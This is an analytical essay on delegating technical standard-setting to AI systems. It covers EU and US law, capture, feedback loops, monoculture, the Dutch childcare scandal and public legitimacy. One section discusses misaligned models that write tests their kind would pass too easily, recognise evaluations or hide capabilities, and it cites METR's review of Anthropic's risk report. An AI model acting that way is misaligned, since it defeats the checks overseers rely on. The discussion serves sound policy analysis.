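Whether Meroni applies to standards bodies is disputed. ANEC and BEUC's *For a ‘Standardisation Governance Act’* (2024) quotes the Commission's position that it "does not delegate political powers" to these bodies. The two consumer groups doubt that this is true of the AI Act, whose proposal required companies to examine their data for "possible biases" without defining bias. They want legislators to bar harmonised standards from defining ethical values or fundamental rights.

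If Meroni does apply, an AI system could probably recalculate a burn threshold from agreed data by an agreed method, but it could not decide what counts as bias or how much a cooler toaster may cost. A strict reading would also bar committees from deciding these things, so Meroni is a better argument for clearer legislation than for committees.

Accountability also requires that people can read the rule, and reading harmonised standards has often cost money. *Is it really all about the money?* explains that the Official Journal publishes only the reference to a harmonised standard, so the European bodies' copyright lets them control who can read the text and on what terms. In Public.Resource.Org (2024), the Court overturned the Commission's refusal to give two non-profit organisations the text of several harmonised standards. Fortuna (2024) reported in *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's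 standards bodies funding* that the Court did so because of an "overriding public interest" in disclosure.

The Court of Justice of the EU returned to the subject in a case about cigarettes. A Dutch foundation that works to prevent youth smoking had asked the authorities to enforce an EU directive's limits on the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette may emit. The directive refers to ISO standards for measuring these emissions, but the Official Journal had not published those standards, as the *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 21 April 2026* (2026) notes. According to IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’*, the Court held that people must have free, effective and non-discriminatory access to such standards, and that the EU must bear the cost.

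The foundation did not get everything it wanted. Eunews (2026) reports that the ISO methods remain the mandatory reference while they are accessible, so nobody can use a different method to have cigarettes taken off the market. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and stressed that it did not affect copyright protection. In December 2024, ISO and the IEC had sued the Commission over disclosure. *Case T-631/24* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) records their argument that the Commission should have consulted them and assessed international standards separately from harmonised ones.

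The cigarette ruling suggests that a standard written by an AI system would need an official text to hand out. If a limit changed whenever a model was retrained, it would have no such text unless the standards body froze and dated each version. The case also shows that access alone restores little accountability. People can read the method and check cigarettes against it, but they can't replace it with one they think is more accurate.

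### What American law would allow

In the United States, the private nondelegation doctrine restricts private parties' ability to exercise Congress's power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. An agency can easily satisfy the doctrine, as the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* shows. The case concerned a fund that telecommunications carriers pay into, which subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Every quarter, a private non-profit company estimates the fund's costs and adds up the carriers' expected revenues. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then sets the rate carriers pay.

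The challengers complained that the FCC was rubber-stamping the company's figures. The Court replied that private advice is lawful if it cannot take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". In the Court's view, the fact that an agency rarely rejects the advice proves little, because the agency and its adviser may have settled their differences beforehand, or the task may leave little to argue about.

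This test requires only that an agency be able to refuse a proposal, but real ratification also requires it to know enough to judge when it should. An American agency could probably approve every temperature limit that an AI system proposed and still satisfy the doctrine, though it would have to give reasons for the resulting rule. It probably could not let a manufacturer's model set binding limits without approving them. In Carter Coal (1936), the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the whole industry, and called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form".

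The rest of the FCC's arrangement would be a good template for an AI system with a narrow task. The company works within detailed rules and may not make policy. If a rule is unclear, it must ask the FCC what it means. It reports its cost estimates at least 60 days before each quarter begins, and anyone harmed by its actions can ask the FCC to consider the matter afresh. If an AI system calculated burn thresholds on these terms, people could question the result and appeal against it.

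The doctrine does not apply to a voluntary standard that no government has adopted. When a federal agency incorporates a private standard into a regulation, federal rules limit the incorporation to the edition the agency approved. Automatic updates to a standard therefore could not change American regulations by themselves.

Other American rules favour standards from committees without making them compulsory. In Circular A-119, revised in 2016, the Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies to prefer standards from bodies that offer openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and consensus. ANSI, which accredits American standards developers, normally expects no single interest category to hold a majority of the voting group, or more than a third of it for safety standards. A developer must tell objectors in writing how it dealt with their objections and that they can appeal.

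A standard that an AI system decided alone would have no consensus behind it. It would probably not get the preference that the government gives consensus standards, and it could not become an American National Standard under ANSI's current rules. An agency could still use it, because the circular permits other kinds of standard.

### When a standards body had to pay

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code that most states have written into law. In 1971 a small company, Hydrolevel, sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel after a short delay when the water ran low. A vice-president of its main competitor, McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for the part of the code covering such devices.

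He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft an inquiry to ASME about devices with a delay. ASME's staff passed it to the chairman, who in effect answered his own question. The reply, on ASME's letterhead, implied that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers.

In ASME v. Hydrolevel (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law for a scheme by agents acting with its apparent authority, although ASME had never approved the scheme and the agents had not acted for its benefit. The Court reasoned that liability would give ASME a reason to supervise its agents. Liability was a serious consequence, and it fell on the organisation that could prevent a repeat.

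A body that published an AI system's text under its own name would find it hard to deny responsibility for it. But the legal rule in Hydrolevel concerns people who act for an organisation, so extending it to software is an inference. The rule would be easiest to apply where a person had tampered with the system to favour a client. A model might instead favour one company's design because of its training data, without anyone intending it. The main antitrust rule against schemes like the one in Hydrolevel punishes agreements, so a company harmed by this unintended bias might have no claim under it.

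Congress reduced the antitrust liability of standards developers in 2004, but only for organisations whose procedures provide for a balance of interests, an appeals process and consensus. A body that replaced its committees with an AI system could lose that protection.

### Capture through the settings

Whoever sets up an AI system that decides standards could influence every clause it writes, whereas the two men in the Hydrolevel case influenced one letter. When they choose a model, they accept whatever preferences its developer trained into it. The objective they set determines how a burn is weighed against the cost of preventing it. The data they choose determines which burns the system can take into account, since hospital records will include some that manufacturers' complaint files miss.

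An AI system's instructions may be the easiest part of it to change. Someone could edit one line in a minute so that the system assumes people touch a toaster's bare metal for 1.5 seconds instead of four. If the temperature limit is set at the upper edge of CENELEC's band, that edit would raise it from 38 to 43 kelvin above room temperature. At ISO, a company that wanted the same change would need support from two-thirds of the voting P-members. Capturing a committee also takes staff, travel and years of meetings, and competitors can see who attends.

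A single company can already set a standard without a committee. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) gives the example of CUDA, Nvidia's computing platform, which became an industry standard for training AI models because so many people used it. People knew CUDA belonged to Nvidia, but if a company's model wrote standards for ISO, the company could have similar reach while the documents carried ISO's name.

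A computer can record settings, which gives them one advantage over conversations between committee members. Hydrolevel learned the full story of the letter only years later, through press reports and a Senate hearing. If a standards body kept every version of its instructions to the system, an investigator could change one line, run the system again and see how far the limit moved. That would reveal influence much more directly than asking committee members about their motives.

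ANSI's balance rule would also have to change. It limits each interest's share of the people who vote on a text, so it would not apply if a model decided the text. A body could instead apply the one-third limit to the people who choose the model, objective, data and instructions. Manufacturers could not then control those choices alone, but the group would need much the same range of members as the committee it replaced.

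### AI systems writing the rules for AI

Control and accountability are harder to settle when an AI system writes a standard about AI, because the company that built the system may have to comply with the standard. Mueller and Yoo argue for governing AI mainly through private consensus standards. They compare these with existing regulation rather than an ideal, and accept that industry capture and a "democratic deficit" are risks. But much of their case depends on having many authors. They value experts close to the technology, participants from outside industry, and competing standards that let people find out which practices work. An AI system could write standards faster than any committee, but it would provide little of this.

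JTC 21 caught the problem with the definition of risk in ISO's standard for managing AI because people with other interests took part. A single AI author would have no such opponents. It might also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned model could write tests that models like itself would pass too easily.

Developers cannot yet rule this out with confidence. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training.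 They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was a fairly light check. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, though it made no redactions.

The conclusion offers only limited reassurance about standard-setting. A system able to maintain every technical standard would probably be more capable than the models under review, so the main reason for thinking those models safe would not apply to it. A biased clause would also fall far below the threshold of catastrophic harm. For example, a test that is slightly too easy for AI systems to pass might do no visible damage for years.

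Anthropic says its report is limited partly because models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes and may have stronger hidden capabilities. The report also includes a review of the risk assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. The review may help find mistakes, much as a model found the flaw in HAWK, but it doesn't make the assessment more independent.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the existing tests. An AI system that wrote the missing standards would be designing the tests people use to decide whether to trust it.

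AI could still help with tests whose value people can check. Researchers can train a model to have a known fault and see whether a test written by an AI system detects it. People would have to decide which faults matter and how often a system may fail, and they would need to keep some of these models secret from the AI system writing the test.

### What each remedy restores

*Published reasons and logs* make it possible again to explain a standard, if people can use them to reproduce the result. A system's own account of why it chose 60 °C for the metal grip is weak evidence, but a record of the source table, the instructions and the model version would probably show that it used the row for wood. A developer may resist publishing all of this because competitors could learn from it.

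*Independent audit* lets evaluators ask questions, though outsiders may have to trust their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had a high level of access, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material, but readers could not check much of the reasoning. Auditing a model that only calculates burn thresholds should involve fewer commercial secrets.

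An auditor also needs independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and METR's employees have social ties to AI companies that might disqualify a financial auditor. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic announced terms that gave six METR staff employee-like access and ended Anthropic's power to veto their reports. Those terms address part of the complaint, but Anthropic still chose to grant them. A standards body could avoid the problem by letting a public authority appoint and pay the auditor.

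ANEC and BEUC have proposed something close to such a forum for harmonised standards. A Standardisation Scrutiny Board inside the Commission, with expertise well beyond engineering, would assess whether drafts comply with EU law, and the Commission would decide based on its assessment. ANEC and BEUC designed the board for standards that committees write, but it could examine an AI system's drafts too. It would connect the resulting standards to an institution that answers to elected politicians. The board would need many staff, since the European system has produced more than 3,600 harmonised standards over three decades.

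A right of appeal restores a way to contest the result only if the people who hear the case can change the text. The FCC's power to consider a complaint afresh is a better model than ANSI's appeals, which mostly concern procedure. An AI system could follow its procedure and still put a wrong figure in the standard. Appeals would have to cover that figure, and both national bodies and people harmed by a product the standard covers should be able to bring them. A standards body might have to limit repetitive appeals, because AI has also made appeals easy to write.

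*Several independently built models* can help a forum see where to look when they disagree, but they do not restore any part of accountability by themselves. Suppose three models each miss a certain kind of error 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it once in 1,000 cases. If half of each model's failures come from a weakness that all three share, perhaps because they were trained on the same faulty textbook, all three miss it about once in 20 cases. Using several suppliers also weakens any one company's control, but not the control of whoever writes the shared objective. Three models that all give too little weight to a child's burn will agree with one another, so comparing them will not reveal the error.

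*A named human owner* again gives people someone to question, who can also face consequences. But the owner can explain the standard only after studying it, and an official who signs hundreds of clauses a week will not have done that. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a machine they barely control. To avoid becoming one, the owner needs time to check drafts, staff who can check them without relying on the system, and the power to stop publication. The standards body should also be liable for what it publishes, as ASME was, because it can buy insurance and compensate people with burned hands, which few individual officials could afford.

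## Whether automatic updating entrenches errors

Liability, appeals and audits all depend on somebody noticing that a standard is wrong. Supporters of delegation promise that errors will be corrected faster if standards update automatically, meaning that their content changes when data or a model changes, without a new human decision. But automatic updating could also entrench errors, if the process that should remove an error hides it or makes it harder to remove. A rule can eliminate the evidence that would show it is wrong, a model can learn from outcomes its own rule produced, one mistake can spread to many standards, and products built to a rule can make it expensive to change. Committees can have all of these problems too, so the question is whether automation makes them worse.

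### Evidence that never reaches the market

Suppose a standard limits the metal surface of a toaster to 60 °C when 65 °C would be just as safe. Manufacturers comply, so there are no records of either burns or harmless use between 60 and 65 °C. A system that updates the standard using data from toasters in people's kitchens therefore has no evidence that the limit is too strict, and buyers keep paying for insulation they don't need.

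Injuries show when a limit is too lax. If the standard allowed 75 °C and people burned themselves, some would go to hospital, and the system could find the pattern if their records named the product.

This difference can push a limit steadily in one direction. Suppose the system lowers the limit by one degree after any year with unusually many burns and raises it only on evidence that hotter surfaces are safe, which market data cannot provide. If chance alone produces such a year one time in five, the limit falls by about four degrees in 20 years. A 12 percent rule applied every year would keep tightening a pollution limit in much the same way.

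A committee relying on the same data would know no more. But some of its members pay for the insulation, so they have a reason to complain, and they can hire a laboratory to test a metal plate at 63 °C. An AI system could order the same test if somebody had told it to look for limits that are too strict as well as too lax.

### Learning from outcomes the rule helped to cause

More often, a rule changes the data without removing them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome. In the paper's example, a bank judges a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

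Suppose the bank keeps retraining its model, and 6% of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate. Each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the real risk through higher interest. The model first predicts 6%, and 9% default. After retraining it predicts 9%, and 10.5% default. The next default rate is 11.25%, and the series approaches 12%. At that point the prediction matches the outcome, so the model passes every check of its accuracy, even though half of the defaults happen only because of the higher interest rates.

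Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes it influences returns the same model. They prove that retraining reaches a stable model if the model's influence on the outcomes is small enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Under similar conditions, the stable model is also close to the one with the lowest possible prediction error.

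That guarantee concerns prediction, and the people affected may care about something else. A model can also lower its error by making outcomes more predictable. In one of the paper's examples, a coin's bias grows with the prediction, and the model with the lowest error makes the coin more biased than the stable model does.

In the Level 5 scenario of Czarny and colleagues, standards adapt to data from installed products that follow those same standards, which creates a loop of this kind. Suppose toasters are hot enough that careful parents keep them at the back of the counter. Few children get burned, so the system raises the temperature limit. The toasters get hotter and parents take more care. The burn figures may stay low, but they don't measure the parents' extra effort.

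*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that retraining in such loops can still recover the part of an outcome that doesn't depend on the model, even when the model's influence is strong, if engineers suitably damp each update. Two successive updates can be enough to measure the feedback. In the bank example, the prediction rises by 3 points and then by 1.5, which shows that half of each change feeds back. Subtracting half of the first prediction (6%) from the second (9%) gives the original risk of 6%.

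This shortcut fails if the borrowers' circumstances or the strength of the feedback change between updates. Hardt also assumes that every kind of case stays in the data, however rare it becomes. The 60-degree limit breaks that assumption, because toasters between 60 and 65 degrees disappear and retraining cannot bring them back.

### The same mistake in many standards

A technical standard is meant to apply the same requirements everywhere, so a committee's mistake in the toaster standard already affects every toaster built to it. A single AI system that writes many standards could repeat the same mistake in those for ovens, kettles and irons.

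Suppose each of 100 standards has a 1% chance of containing a certain serious error. On average, one of them will contain it. If the standards have independent authors, six or more are very unlikely to contain it. If one model writes them all and the error would come from a single blind spot, there is a 99% chance that none of them contains it and a 1% chance that all of them do. One advantage of using the model is that a single repair can correct all 100 standards once somebody finds the error.

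People often compare this risk to a single disease destroying a field of identical crops, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that relying on the same algorithm can do harm even without such a disaster. In their model, two firms hire in turn from the same candidates, and each can use its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Both firms can rationally choose the algorithm and yet hire worse people, on average, than if both had used their recruiters. This happens because the second firm gets the next candidate on the same ranking, whereas its own recruiter would assess the remaining candidates afresh and might notice someone the algorithm ranked too low.

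Standards bodies don't compete for candidates, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but they too can benefit from a fresh look. The loss is also limited, at least in hiring. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) studied a more general version with any number of firms and sources of advice. They showed that if the advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than wrongly, the firms together still get at least half the value they could have achieved. They consider this reassuring, but losing half the benefit of a safety standard would be serious.

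Using models from several companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. When one model graded the others, it overrated weaker models because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. This is a problem for Level 5, where the review of changes is also automatic.

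People's errors are not fully independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that the forecasting errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But the models were biased on largely the same topics as people had been before ChatGPT existed. That comparison covers only five topics, so it is weak evidence, though a committee may well share some blind spots with a model that learned from human writing.

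### Opinions that return as evidence

Human reviewers can't check a system independently if they learned what they know from it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models how this could make a group certain of something false. In the model, each person measures an unknown quantity and tells an AI system what they believe. The system combines these beliefs and reports back. Everyone treats the report as new evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the system. This makes them more confident, and the system learns from that confidence in the next round.

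The outcome depends on the product of the number of people, the weight the system gives each person's belief, and the weight each person gives the system's. A weight of 1 means taking the stated confidence at face value. Everyone's belief approaches the truth if the product is at most 1, but the group settles on a wrong value if it is higher. A committee of 20 therefore goes wrong if both weights exceed about 0.22. Further measurements don't correct the error, because the feedback between the members and the system grows faster than the evidence.

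The empirical support is weaker than the theorem. In simulations with 100 artificial users, opinions on all four topics ended up near one extreme. Qiu and colleagues also analysed real conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT's models. The range of moral, political and religious ideas narrowed over time among users of GPT-4 but widened among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among GPT-3.5 Turbo users, the range did turn downward when new versions arrived, but Qiu and colleagues aren't sure why. An analysis of individual heavy users pointed the same way on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

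A standards body could avoid the double counting by basing updates on the original measurements and keeping members' opinions separate. That would work for burn thresholds but would be harder for a value such as an acceptable level of risk, where opinions are the evidence.

### Products built to the rule

Even an error that everyone can see may take too much money and effort to remove. The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that the QWERTY keyboard survived because typists had learned it and manufacturers built what typists knew. Brian Arthur gave a general model of such path dependence in 1989. In his model, each new user prefers one of two technologies but also benefits from choosing what others use. If chance gives one technology a large enough lead, everyone who comes later picks it, even if the other would have served them better in the long run. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis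 dispute that QWERTY is inferior, so the keyboard can illustrate how an error might persist but doesn't prove that one did.

The effect of changing a surface temperature limit depends on the direction of the change. Raising the limit from 60 to 65 degrees requires no redesign, because every existing toaster still complies. (A firm that has just invested in insulation might still object, since its rivals could now build more cheaply.) Lowering it from 65 to 60 requires new designs and leaves firms with stock they can't sell. Existing products therefore mainly make it harder to correct limits that are too lax, while missing evidence makes it harder to correct limits that are too strict. Where equipment has to work together, a change in either direction can be disruptive, which is why Bitcoin still has its miscount.

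Automatic updating could make errors less entrenched. Suppose an error in a standard makes a toaster part faulty, manufacturers sell a million toasters a year, and replacing each part costs €5. Correcting the error would cost €1.25 million after three months and €25 million after five years. But manufacturers can't order tooling for a limit that may change next month. They might design for the strictest limit they expect, so even fewer products would provide evidence that a laxer limit is safe.

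### How many errors are in force at once

A simple calculation brings speed and concealment together. The average number of errors in force equals the number of new errors per year times the years each one lasts. All the figures here are illustrative:

| Arrangement | New errors per year | Years until repair | Errors in force on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee revises every 5 years, 10% chance of an error each time | 0.02 | 5 | 0.1 |
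| Monthly updates, 1% chance of an error each time | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| The same monthly updates, but feedback hides errors for 5 years | 0.12 | 5 | 0.6 |

The monthly system makes six times as many errors as the committee. It still does better than the committee if it repairs them within three months, but much worse if it leaves them unrepaired. The two perform equally if the monthly system's errors last ten months. Automation can lose its advantage even if only some errors stay hidden. If seven out of eight errors last three months and the eighth lasts five years, the monthly system does slightly worse than the committee.

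Committees can miss errors too. If their errors lasted ten years instead of five, the average would be 0.2, a third of the 0.6 for monthly updates with hidden errors. Frequent updating is worthwhile when mistakes show up quickly, such as when two devices fail to connect, but fewer changes may be safer when mistakes stay hidden.

The calculation counts every error equally, although an error in a small monthly adjustment will often do less damage than one in a complete revision. It also assumes a chance of error that nobody has measured for an automatically updated standard.

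### The Dutch risk model

The algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal learned partly from cases it had selected itself, according to a letter to parliament from the Dutch finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Between April 2013 and November 2019, it gave new and changed applications a risk score from 0 to 1 each month, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Staff initially trained it mainly on applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. They later added cases the model had selected, along with some chosen at random.

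One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and a "no" raised the score. According to the ministry, the indicator's weight fell over the years as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. Staff removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018. In this respect the loop corrected itself rather than entrenching the indicator, but only after more than five years in which people without Dutch nationality faced extra suspicion.

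High scores led to checks, which produced the evidence that made the correction possible. Applications with low scores were checked only if staff chose them at random, so mistakes among them were harder to find.

Other errors could have gone uncorrected because officials decided which applications counted as incorrect. The ministry admits that officials sometimes wrongly cut a benefit when parents had not sent documents or the tax authority had not recorded them properly. If such cases went back into the training data as incorrect applications, the model would have learned to find people who struggle with paperwork. The letter doesn't say whether this happened, but it does say that low-income families and people without a partner were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest scores, and that some bias can't be ruled out. It attributes the overrepresentation partly to demographics, since low-income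 families receive the largest benefits. Staff had evaluated how the model worked technically and what it yielded, but had not thought enough about its purpose or its overall results.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) criticises the model's secrecy and its ability to change without explicit programming, and describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal. Officials who checked an application did not know why the model had picked it, and parents often could not find out what they had supposedly done wrong. The law was also so harsh that a family could lose all its childcare benefit over a missing signature.

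The scandal shows that people can run such a loop for years without asking whether its examples are right. It doesn't show that retraining caused most of the harm, because officials, not the model, decided each case. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, fined the finance minister €2.75 million, partly because the model used nationality. Compensation had passed €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, an average of about €40,400 for each recognised parent, according to government figures published by the upper house of parliament (Eerste Kamer, 2026). In February 2026, the data protection authority was still assessing the tax authority's plan to test its selection tools (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak*, letter, 2026).

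### Errors that people left in place

Human processes can also keep an error that outsiders have already found. Dual_EC_DRBG was a method for generating the random numbers used to make encryption keys. ISO and the IEC included it in a standard in 2005, and NIST followed in 2006. It relied on two published constants of unexplained origin. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept secret information that would let them predict the generator's output from a short sample.

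NIST nevertheless kept the method. It advised against using it in September 2013, after newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST removed the method from its recommendations in 2014, about seven years after the public warning.

Open review worked, because outsiders found the weakness about a year after NIST published the method. The failure was in deciding to act on the finding. An automatic system might have withdrawn the method within days of the 2007 finding, but only if the people who controlled its settings wanted it to. An intelligence agency with access to those settings could have protected the weakness just as well. The case is also poor evidence about honest mistakes, since the weakness was probably deliberate.

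The 1978 US guidelines on employee selection failed in a different way. They were written for paper tests and stayed the same while employers turned to AI tools. As Just Security explains, they set out how to compare pass rates between groups, how large a gap signals a problem and what kind of study shows that a test predicts performance at work. Under their best-known threshold, a pass rate below four-fifths of another group's is generally treated as evidence of a discriminatory effect. If 50% of men and 35% of women pass a test, for example, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which falls below the threshold.

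The age of the guidelines doesn't prove that their content is wrong. Anyone can still compare pass rates when an AI system does the selecting, and employers and courts know what to expect from a stable threshold. But the case shows that a text can go 48 years without an update when nobody has to reconsider it. An automatic system might have updated the guidelines sooner, but it would have lacked evidence of its own, because employers never learn how rejected applicants would have done the job.

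### Safeguards and what they cost

Data from settings the rule doesn't govern are the most direct remedy for missing evidence. A laboratory can heat a plate to 63 °C whatever the standard allows, and a country with a different limit may have years of useful records. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey with the same main title as the paper by Perdomo and colleagues, describes a proof that retraining stabilizes if a small enough share of the new data comes from earlier models. This doesn't guarantee that it settles on the right answer.

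A standards body could also let a few manufacturers sell toasters above the limit to adults who agree to the risk. But to be 95% confident that fewer than one toaster in 10,000 burns someone each year, researchers would need about 30,000 toasters in use for a year without a burn. Laboratory work is a cheaper and safer way to study rare injuries.

Some data are no longer independent of AI. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that filtering AI-written text out of training data can't restore the independence of people whose behaviour AI has already shaped. This matters little for the burn threshold, because AI doesn't change the temperature at which skin burns. It matters more for data on how carefully people handle a toaster or how much risk they consider normal.

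Trial periods catch errors before they spread, but they also delay repairs. In the earlier calculation, a six-month trial for every change would lengthen the repair time from three months to nine and raise the average from 0.03 to 0.09, almost the committee's figure. If the trial caught half of the errors, the average would be 0.045. If the system could also revert to an already tested version without a trial, the average would drop to 0.015. A six-month trial would still miss slow failures, such as insulation that crumbles after three years.

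*Limits on each change* have a similar drawback. They keep a bad update small, but with a cap of two kelvin per revision, raising the limit from 60 °C to 65 °C takes three revisions. The cap therefore needs an exception for urgent corrections, and people should decide when to use it, since a system that has misread its data will also misjudge what is urgent.

Expiry dates make people review a clause even when no injuries have drawn attention to it. If the 1978 guidelines had expired every ten years, they would have come up for renewal four times by 2018. But renewal can easily become a formality, especially when market data show no sign of a problem. The committee could require new evidence from outside the range the rule allows, such as a test just above the current limit. It would also need a fallback limit in case the clause lapsed.

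*Version freezes* give people time to find out whether a change worked. Suppose manufacturers sell 100,000 toasters a month and one in 10,000 burns someone each year. Each month's toasters would cause about ten burns a year, give or take three by chance, so nobody could detect a 20% increase, which is only two more burns. If one version stayed in force for a year, its toasters would cause about 120 burns annually, give or take 11, and a 20% increase would add 24, which would probably stand out. A system that changes the limit every month may therefore be reacting mostly to chance. Manufacturers would also have to mark each toaster with the version it follows, because a burn in November may come from a toaster built to the limit in force in March.

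A standard can be returned to an earlier version quickly (*rollback*), but products already built to the faulty version take longer to fix. If a faulty update allowed dangerous toasters for three months, 300,000 of them would still be in people's kitchens after the correction, and only a recall would remove them. Software is the easiest to roll back, often within hours, provided that other devices still accept the earlier version. If a market surveillance authority sees a cluster of burns from toasters, it should be able to restore the last frozen version of the standard immediately and look for the cause afterwards.

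## Whether people and governments accept rules made by AI

Rolling back a faulty standard works only if manufacturers follow the restored version, and a standards body usually can't order them to. It needs them to believe that it has the right to decide, or at least to find its documents useful. Surveys can measure whether manufacturers believe the body has that right, but can't show that the belief is justified.

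### An EU budget divided by an algorithm

An early experiment measured people's belief in all three kinds of legitimacy. In April 2019 the social scientists Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked members of a German online panel how they viewed the division of the EU's annual budget among policy areas. Each of the 572 people in the final sample read one of three short texts, in which EU politicians decided alone, an AI system decided alone, or an AI system suggested a budget and politicians passed it. Everyone saw the same pie chart of the budget, so only the procedure differed.

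Participants then rated statements from 1 to 5. For input legitimacy, the statements were about whether people like them could influence the decision, and for procedural legitimacy, whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. Output legitimacy had two parts: whether the process would reach goals such as protecting the environment, and whether participants accepted the decision. The table shows how far the average ratings differed from those for politicians deciding alone:

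| What people rated | AI suggests, politicians decide | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Having a say | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Fair procedure | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Reaching the goals | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Accepting the decision | +0.03 | −0.35 |

All four differences for AI alone were statistically significant, but for the mixed arrangement only the first was. Starke and Lünich had expected AI to score well on results, but it scored lowest there too. The budget was identical in every version, so people evidently judged it differently depending on who had produced it. The politicians also scored low on giving people a say, with an average of 1.90.

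Participants rated the mixed arrangement 4.16 out of 5 for automation, close to AI alone (4.52) and far above politicians alone (2.11). They still accepted its decision as readily as the politicians' own. They seem to have done so because politicians had to approve it, although nobody told them how often politicians would reject a suggestion. If automation bias led politicians to approve suggestions without scrutiny, the public might keep accepting the decisions even though the main reason for doing so was gone.

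The sample was well educated and did not represent Germany as a whole. The texts also did not specify what the AI system was trying to achieve, only that it used all available data to deliver optimal results. Some participants may have objected to that vagueness more than to the use of AI.

### Wind turbines and a citizens' council

In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) asked much the same questions about a more technical decision, where to build wind turbines in Germany. They surveyed 1,205 people in July and August 2022, with quotas to match the population's age, gender and education. In one version, an AI system proposed sites using technical and geographical data and information about local acceptance, and in the other, a citizens' council proposed them. In both versions, a regional authority had to approve the sites.

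The citizens' council scored about 3.0 for giving people a say and the AI system about 2.8. Lünich and colleagues detected no difference in perceived fairness, expected results or acceptance of the decision. German planners don't routinely use citizens' councils, and the researchers suggest that the gap might be smaller if they compared AI with the ordinary procedure. The study had no group in which AI decided alone, so it can't show how much the authority's approval mattered.

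Half the participants also read a statement by a German minister that presented energy as a security issue. The statement made no detectable difference to how they rated either procedure. This result does not support the idea that urgency makes people more willing to accept AI, although many people may already have seen energy as a security issue a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

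People's opinions of wind power predicted their acceptance of the sites far better than who had proposed them. Manufacturers may react to standards in the same way. If a toaster maker learns that the surface limit will drop to 38 kelvin above room temperature, it will probably work out the cost before asking who chose the limit.

### Performance, vetoes and technical questions

The evidence is strongest for a human veto, though it comes from only one experiment about one budget. In that 2019 experiment, people rated the AI system's decision clearly higher when politicians had to approve it.

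Neither experiment tested whether a good track record helps, and the older studies that Lünich and colleagues review have mixed results. In one, Americans thought AI was more competent than people at the tax authority but saw human decisions as more sincere and benevolent. Another found that human mistakes damaged perceived legitimacy more than algorithmic ones did. Yet research on "algorithm aversion" finds that people become less willing to delegate to an algorithm after it makes a poor choice. A standards body couldn't safely assume that people would still accept an AI system after its first dangerous clause, even if it had performed well for ten years.

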